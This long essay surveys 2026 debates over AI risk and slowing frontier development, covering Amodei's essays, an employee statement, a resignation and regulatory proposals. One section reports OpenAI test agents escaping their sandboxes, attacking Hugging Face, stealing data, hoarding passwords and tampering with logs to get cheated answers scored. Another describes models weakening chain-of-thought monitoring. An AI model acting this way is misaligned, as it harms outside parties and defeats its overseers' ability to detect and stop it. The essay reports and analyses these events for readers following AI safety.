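Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, read the essay as both a sincere warning and a "novella-length marketing message". He noted that Amodei often presented Claude's "constitution", the document Anthropic uses to shape the model's character, as a defence against the risks. Kahn also gave some reason to discount Amodei's dates. Early in 2025, Amodei had predicted that AI would write up to 90% of code within six to nine months. This was roughly true at Anthropic, but the share was 20% to 40% at most other businesses.

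Kahn reports that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Their stakes are worth more than $20 billion each after the share listing, so each founder would give away more than $16 billion. If they keep the promise, greed is a poor explanation for what they say about AI, though they could still be seeking influence.

People who found such warnings alarmist mostly dismissed them without discussing the arguments behind them. Huang told Axios in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that "science fiction" shouldn't drive policy (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*).

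Amodei had used the same phrase about people more worried than he is. He wrote that some of them talked about AI in a "quasi-religious" way, with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. This criticism displeased them, and Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, though he thought the essay was good in many respects.

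The disagreement was about instrumental convergence. Amodei argued that pessimists assume an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas real models are psychologically more complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that AI could kill everyone, replied that a superintelligence that wants a hundred things is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips, because power helps with all of them.

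Yudkowsky is right that the argument doesn't need a single goal. But Amodei also said the argument is too vague to prove that catastrophe is inevitable, and the philosophers who doubt that AI will pursue power would agree with him. Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, answered this better by saying that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof, since a company building something that might destroy the world should have to show that it won't.

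Mowshowitz also objected to the ending, in which Amodei said Anthropic would keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. Altman's 2015 race argument began with the same premise, but Amodei's version also included an enemy. A month later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat America's autocratic adversaries. If losing to China is also an existential threat, slowing down looks dangerous too.

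### The government acts against Anthropic

Amodei wrote that statement during a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wouldn't drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blacklisted the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei told CBS crossing those lines would be "contrary to American values". The company knowingly risked government business, which is hard to explain if its principles are purely commercial. But the restrictions concerned what people might do with an AI that follows orders, so they are weak evidence that the company fears AI disobeying them.

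In June the administration put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after someone found a way round their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both. According to Masnick, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Masnick also noted that investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were cheering. The government lifted the controls by 1 July, after Anthropic added safeguards.

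Amodei had just asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and Anthropic was the first company to have a similar power used against it. This counts against the view that he expected such a power to be used mainly against his rivals. It also shows why he wanted protection against arbitrary decisions.

By September Trump's allies were attacking Amodei personally. In *Scoop*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo they obtained that was circulating in the White House. In it, a political adviser to Trump claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the builders. Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't identify with the term. The adviser also brought up shrimp welfare, abortion and the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, none of which is relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

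Huang was more direct, telling CBS that month that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030. He said the people predicting it made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He inferred a motive from his own disbelief and admitted that he didn't know what it was, though he suggested that the companies wanted relief from existing laws. Only weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026), *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

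Nvidia profits when AI companies move quickly, which is a good reason to give less weight to Huang's estimate of zero. It can also profit from some fears about AI. A week after the interview was broadcast, Nvidia launched a product to stop AI agents from going rogue and said it could have prevented the Hugging Face hack.

At a White House lunch on 29 September, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his AI warnings. He answered that it was important to be honest, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

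Two weeks earlier, Sacks, who was no longer AI czar, had put a harder challenge to the company. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told both companies to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return, and that he wanted product liability rather than government approval to keep developers careful. Lawsuits are little help against extinction, but the first part of his challenge is fair, because Anthropic could slow down without anyone's permission. Its reason for not doing so, that less careful companies would overtake it, is only as strong as the race argument.

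## The July 2026 statement by more than 1,100 AI company employees

Sacks told worried companies to slow down on their own. Many of their employees think no company can do that for long while its rivals keep going. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of these employees asked the US government for help. Earlier that year, AI workers had mostly voiced their fears individually.

### Scattered warnings in February

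Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that in one week in February, an Anthropic researcher announced he was leaving, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns. Hieu Pham, another OpenAI employee, wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." OpenAI also broke up its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

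The few people who left had different reasons, and leaving to write poetry is weak evidence about where AI is heading. Axios found that most people at the companies still expected to be able to steer the technology without great harm, and that existential risk got little attention in the White House or Congress.

That changed over the next five months, mainly because of what the companies disclosed about their own models. In April, Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking abilities. In June, it reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The Hugging Face attack came next.

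### The attack on Hugging Face

Accounts give different months for the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents were already misbehaving before it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first found unauthorised ways to contact each other and reach the internet in May, during training. They began attacking Hugging Face around 10 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

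OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck left their test environment and searched other companies' systems for solutions. They took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, where no human had told them to go. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating but had concluded that the scoring software would reject it. They were wrong, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

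Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately took part between 7 and 13 July, and some tried to tamper with logs so that the scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI chose the period under review, which limits the investigators' independence somewhat, but they wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had marked.

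Yann LeCun said that the agents did exactly what somebody had asked and that their sandboxes were badly designed. The sandboxes did fail, but the rest of his explanation fits the evidence less well. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and the group went ahead anyway. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the others. This is the kind of power-seeking that sceptics of instrumental convergence doubt, though it was on a small scale and aimed at a test score.

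The damage was modest, and OpenAI could still shut the test down. The delay in discovering the breach was more worrying, because people can't switch off a system if they don't know it is doing anything wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. One of its teams had seen some of the agents' misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't grasp its significance.

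OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and illustrated its account with the boat-racing agent that Clark and Amodei wrote about in 2016.

### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission. It is a few sentences long, and the signatories worded nearly every sentence so that people with different fears could agree to it.

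The employees began by writing that AI could help create a "dramatically better future", but that this isn't guaranteed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this far too mild. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, he wrote, nobody would open with how much it might improve the commute. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces Soares's criticism and partly agrees, but thinks fewer people would have signed if the statement had named the existential threat. He is probably right, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people fear extinction.

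The statement then says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that there is "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The fear is of recursive self-improvement, and many of the people who would see it first signed the statement.

They then wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Soares suspected that outsiders would take "emerging risks", in the same clause, to mean incidents like the Hugging Face attack, while signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate.

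Finally, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down now, and they didn't describe the tools or say who should decide to use them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies in a given territory develop AI above a specified level of capability. To do this, a government would need to measure capability and check that nobody was training a stronger model in secret.

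### Would the companies slow down together?

The signatories wanted a government involved because, they said, every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They concluded that somebody has to make it possible for everyone to slow down. In the race argument, the same pressure is a reason for a careful developer to keep building.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) invokes a game theory problem in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Some signatories seem to have had a more hopeful situation in mind. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In a true prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge wouldn't help, because a company would still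 prefer to race even if it knew its rival would slow down.

Common knowledge can help if a company is frightened enough. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher numbers represent outcomes a company prefers.

| The company's choice | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if it mostly wants to win | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if it fears that winning in a hurry would be a catastrophe | 2.5 | 2 |

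A company that mostly wants to win always scores one point more by racing. A frightened company scores higher by slowing down if its rival does too. Let *q* be the chance that the rival slows down. The frightened company then scores 1 + 2*q* on average by slowing down and 2 + 0.5*q* by racing, so it should slow down when *q* is above two-thirds.

Inspections would be enough for two frightened companies, because each would become more confident in the other. Companies that mostly want to win would also need to face penalties. The statement could cover either case, but penalties are a much bigger request, and the signatories may not have agreed about them.

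### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from that day. Mowshowitz reports 1,224 by the next day, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever.

Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed the statement. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Other signatories included Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, and the OpenAI managers Mark Chen and Saachi Jain.

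Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories that evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The Google share is probably too high, because some of its signatories worked in other parts of Google. Meta had 62 signatories at launch. Most employees at each of these companies hadn't signed. Many may not have had time to on the first day, and the totals include recruiters and salespeople who may have felt the subject was outside their work. Still, the figures don't support the idea that these companies are full of terrified people, although senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other employees.

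Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg weren't among the leading signatories, and Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Altman and Hassabis had signed a 2023 statement that, unlike this one, mentioned extinction.

### Why they signed

Seventy signatories added personal comments at launch, which are more revealing than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate "to survive". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

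Others were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta expected AI to turn out well but thought the chance of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned slowdown to one that governments improvise in a crisis.

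Several signatories distrusted the remedy. Joshua Achiam, who had headed OpenAI's mission alignment team, hoped the tools wouldn't be "expansive or excessive" and wasn't sure automated research was the right thing to control. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would give a few people control of AI, much as OpenAI's founders had worried about an AGI dictatorship.

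Some of these people are hard to dismiss as naive. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that the models were doing more of this work every month. He might be wrong about where this leads, but he presumably understands how the systems work. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

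An anonymous Anthropic employee complained that politicians still suspected the warnings were marketing, while people inside the companies were arguing about whether AI would advance beyond their control in two years or four. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models, but signed the statement out of concern for poorly secured hospitals.

### Staff and executives on the same side

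Neel Nanda was the only current employee who put his name to the 2024 "right to warn" letter, which made demands of AI companies. He also signed the July 2026 statement, along with about 190 Google colleagues and several of the industry's most senior executives.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported their support on the day it came out. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI, and Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

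Executives could agree more easily this time because the signatories were asking for action from Washington rather than from their employers. Signing was therefore fairly safe for most of them, and a signature is weaker evidence of conviction than Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, including some at companies that had endorsed the statement.

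A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought the statement would fail for the same reason. The commenter argued that employees have power over their managers, as OpenAI's staff showed when they got Altman back, but much less over a government, and compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons after helping to build them.

### The critics

The AI Daily Brief lists the main complaints about the statement: that it is regulatory capture, that it is virtue signalling, that it is naive about China, and that it calls on Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves.

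The accusation of regulatory capture doesn't fit pacing well, because a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading developers first and give everyone else time to catch up. It makes more sense if the tools for pacing turn into licences or inspections that smaller developers can't afford, and the statement is too vague to rule that out.

The complaint about China is stronger. Alex Zhao of OpenAI, who signed the statement, feared that competition with China would push developers to take terrible risks. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had just reached the frontier, so American companies could have quickly lost their lead if they alone slowed down. Lifland and colleagues replied that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and might steal American methods. This effect would weaken as Chinese developers came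 to rely on their own research.

Kimi K3 also made the companies' positions look inconsistent. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang published a letter in favour of open models four days before the statement, with support from OpenAI, Google and Meta. A company can support both open models and pacing, but because nobody can recall an open model after its release, the company has to explain which ones are too dangerous to release.

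OpenAI's conduct shows that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, and in early August it slowed the release of its next model, Astra. But on 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had made advances on ten major open mathematical problems, so the pause can't have held the company back much.

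### Washington's answer

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg asking them to pause development, which was more than the signatories had requested (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). He reminded them that their companies had each said they would stop or pause if their systems became too risky to control. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, had already reported that several outside safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached the level of risk at which OpenAI had promised to pause. OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether the attack had reached that level.

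The White House had been discussing pacing with Altman, who wanted the government to control the tools and decide when to use them, but in those meetings he talked mainly about how capable Astra would be. Axios reported in early August that the administration was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Such a process would let officials examine a model but wouldn't give them a way to slow the research behind it.

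President Trump dismissed the calls for guardrails in September, after Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

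## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the chief executives' response, late 2026

Within seven weeks of the employees' statement, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive had both published essays saying that AI was advancing too fast. Between the two essays, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for both companies, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly.

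### "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). In it, he recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results suggesting that they could train models to reason at scale. They stayed at the office, trying to take in the idea that they would see machines smarter than people in their lifetimes. By 2026, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and he worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

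Most of his case rests on the weaknesses of current alignment methods. He described two:

- Developers reward a model for behaving well during training, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but the model may not apply the lesson in situations that the training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, kept to a rule against manipulating people but still did other things that went against the spirit of their training.
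- Developers steer a model towards the better-behaved parts of the text it learned from. If they then train it hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend well-meaning thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal.

Since neither method is reliable, developers have to check the results. OpenAI mainly does this by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki wrote that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without written reasoning.

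He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. This is the race argument again, though he stressed that he didn't think greatly speeding up research was the right choice for the field as a whole. His second reason to keep going was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, but he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

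OpenAI showed little sign of slowing down that week. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay appeared. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, it announced on the day of the essay that it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. At the briefing about the proof, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

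### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, the day of that briefing. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

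Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. This was also a criticism of the theory behind Anthropic, that a safety-minded developer should be at the frontier. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes from former employees, which had mostly been aimed at OpenAI.

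Coxon expected people to call his warning publicity and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". By his account, executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but he had heard the same people express fear in private. If Coxon is right, these insiders understate their fears in public, whereas critics usually accuse insiders of exaggerating.

Two of his former colleagues quickly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", as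 quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Marks, posting in a personal capacity, said researchers could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but couldn't dependably align them, and that companies kept building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

### Was it marketing before a share listing?

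According to Axios, critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would benefit them as the dominant incumbents. Both companies were planning to go public at the time. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing in June and was reportedly hoping for a valuation of almost $2 trillion, while OpenAI was preparing its own offering.

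This explanation doesn't fit Coxon. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. They would have vested in about early November, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. His decision to leave at such an expensive time, like Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, is strong evidence that he believed what he said, though not that he was right.

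Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less than Coxon did. But if their statements were meant as advertising to prospective shareholders, it would be strange for the head of alignment science to say that his company had no plan for aligning the product it was trying to build. Marks's claim about senior employees also has some support in the July statement, which senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff.

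The listing gave Anthropic another reason not to hide the danger. Nolan points out that American companies must disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectus they publish before going public. If a company told investors much less than its researchers were telling the public, the investors could later accuse it of concealment. The company's official warnings from then on are therefore weaker evidence that its executives were frightened, since lawyers would want some of them anyway.

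Axios took the warnings seriously because its reporters had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, who had sounded increasingly alarmed and had seen models that the public hadn't. Those are reasonable grounds for listening to them, but outsiders have to trust evidence they can't examine. Axios conceded that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

### How soon is "by the end of the decade"?

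Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That was less than four and a half years away, even if the decade runs to the end of 2030, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. If Hubinger's chance were exactly 10% and spread evenly over that period, it would be about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Someone could therefore accept Hubinger's estimate and still think a catastrophe by Coxon's date very unlikely. Even so, a 4% chance of everyone dying is an extraordinary risk for an employee to attribute to the work. "Could" is consistent with a chance of either 4% or 40%, and many readers probably took it to mean something closer to 40%.

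Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. As Nolan describes them, the survey questions set no deadline, so even the 10% answer is a much milder view than Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years.

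Jensen Huang answered that month that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030. Even if the chance were 4%, the world would survive past that date in 24 cases out of 25, so its survival would be weak evidence that his estimate was the better one. Shorter-term forecasts will be a more useful test, and Dario Amodei made one four days after Coxon resigned.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

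Amodei (2026) took the title of *We Must Pace the Frontier* from the employees' statement. He wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave two reasons why he had changed his mind over the previous few months.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation. He thought this could, if left unchecked, outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

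The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei accepted that it had done little damage, but thought that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and noted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

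That gives a date between March and September 2027, which is unusually specific for a warning of this kind. But Amodei said such agents could do this, not that they would, so if it doesn't happen in 2027, that won't prove him wrong. His forecast that AI would soon write most code came true at Anthropic well before it did at most other businesses, which is some reason to expect his dates to be too early.

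He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
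3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify that everyone was complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting in outside evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. Outside evaluation can make a later agreement to slow down more credible, but it doesn't by itself slow development. Amodei left the slowing to the steps that need other people's cooperation.

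He also defended not having supported a pause in 2023, writing that the question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" He argued that models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use it to reduce the risk greatly.

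This argument is fair for research on deception, which needs a model capable of deceiving, but weaker for everything else. Amodei has said that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, when models were far less capable than in 2023, so some of that work was evidently possible with weaker models. Governments could also have used the time, for example to set up a licensing agency like the one Altman had proposed.

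### Altman and Musk agree

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, and that Huang dissented. Agreeing committed them to nothing specific, so it was easier than signing the 2023 pause letter, which Altman and Hassabis hadn't done.

OpenAI's lobbying is a better guide than its public statements to what it would accept. Pachocki had written that third-party auditors could enforce mandatory safety standards. Within days, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or block plans in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

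Someone could consistently support national or international audits while opposing separate requirements in each state, as OpenAI had argued over California's SB 1047 in 2024. But two years later there was still no federal alternative. OpenAI also told Axios that it was working on safeguards governments hadn't yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that the company didn't have such a policy yet and called that "the big issue". In a personal essay, Ball had described AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

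On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later described the accord more favourably, writing that it had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

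### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic went ahead with its share listing, which raised $81 billion, the most in history, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic had once counted the AI safety community as its closest ally, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

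Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, and this time he announced several changes at Anthropic:

- It would start the main training of its next model in January at the earliest, rather than November, so that it could improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal.
- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it wouldn't use that model for research on making future models more capable.
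- It would pause the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- It was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

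These are real changes, and a company that cared only about revenue would have little reason to make them. Amodei noted that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The staff moves involved 100 people, less than 2% of the roughly 5,600 Anthropic employees on LinkedIn that summer, but they included several of the most senior people in capabilities research. Parekh writes that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

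Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Shareholders may think a careful company is worth more in the long run. Or they may have been relieved, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown. Caution is weaker evidence of sincerity if it raises the share price than if it lowers it. But if it does raise the share price, that would be good news for anyone who wants companies to be careful, because even companies that cared only about their share price would have a reason to be.

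### From company policy to law

Anthropic already had rules for slowing down. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls the first of its kind, ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. But companies can change policies they write themselves, and Pachocki wanted to turn such policies, including OpenAI's, into "widely mandated safety bars".

By November Amodei wanted something similar. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements for a federal law:

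1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and could block internal training as well as releases.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
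5. The law would block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The last of these applies the idea behind the Responsible Scaling Policy to everyone. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill had become public in October, and David Sacks had complained that it would cover many companies that weren't close to the frontier. Parekh writes that the framework in the second essay applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly meets that objection.

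Amodei also addressed two other common suspicions about industry-backed laws. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points. A company seeking regulatory capture would normally ask for the opposite, because it would benefit greatly from a weak federal law that overrode state laws and limited its liability.

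### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The proposed waiting period is aimed at what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. Companies have used AI for years in smaller ways, such as writing code to filter data, and he doesn't want to ban that. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it starts to shape the next one.

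Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed by the 14-day wait. He supposed that six more generations of models would pass before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking over, and that progress stopped completely during each wait. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months.

Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Suppose the new model would make their work *m* times as fast. The work they do during a wait of *w* days would have taken *w*/*m* days with the new model, so the rule delays them by only *w* − *w*/*m* days. The delay increases with the speedup the new model would bring, which is sensible, but it can never be longer than the wait itself.

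| Wait for each model | Total delay over six models, if a new model doubles the speed of research | Total delay if research stops completely during the wait |
|---|---|---|
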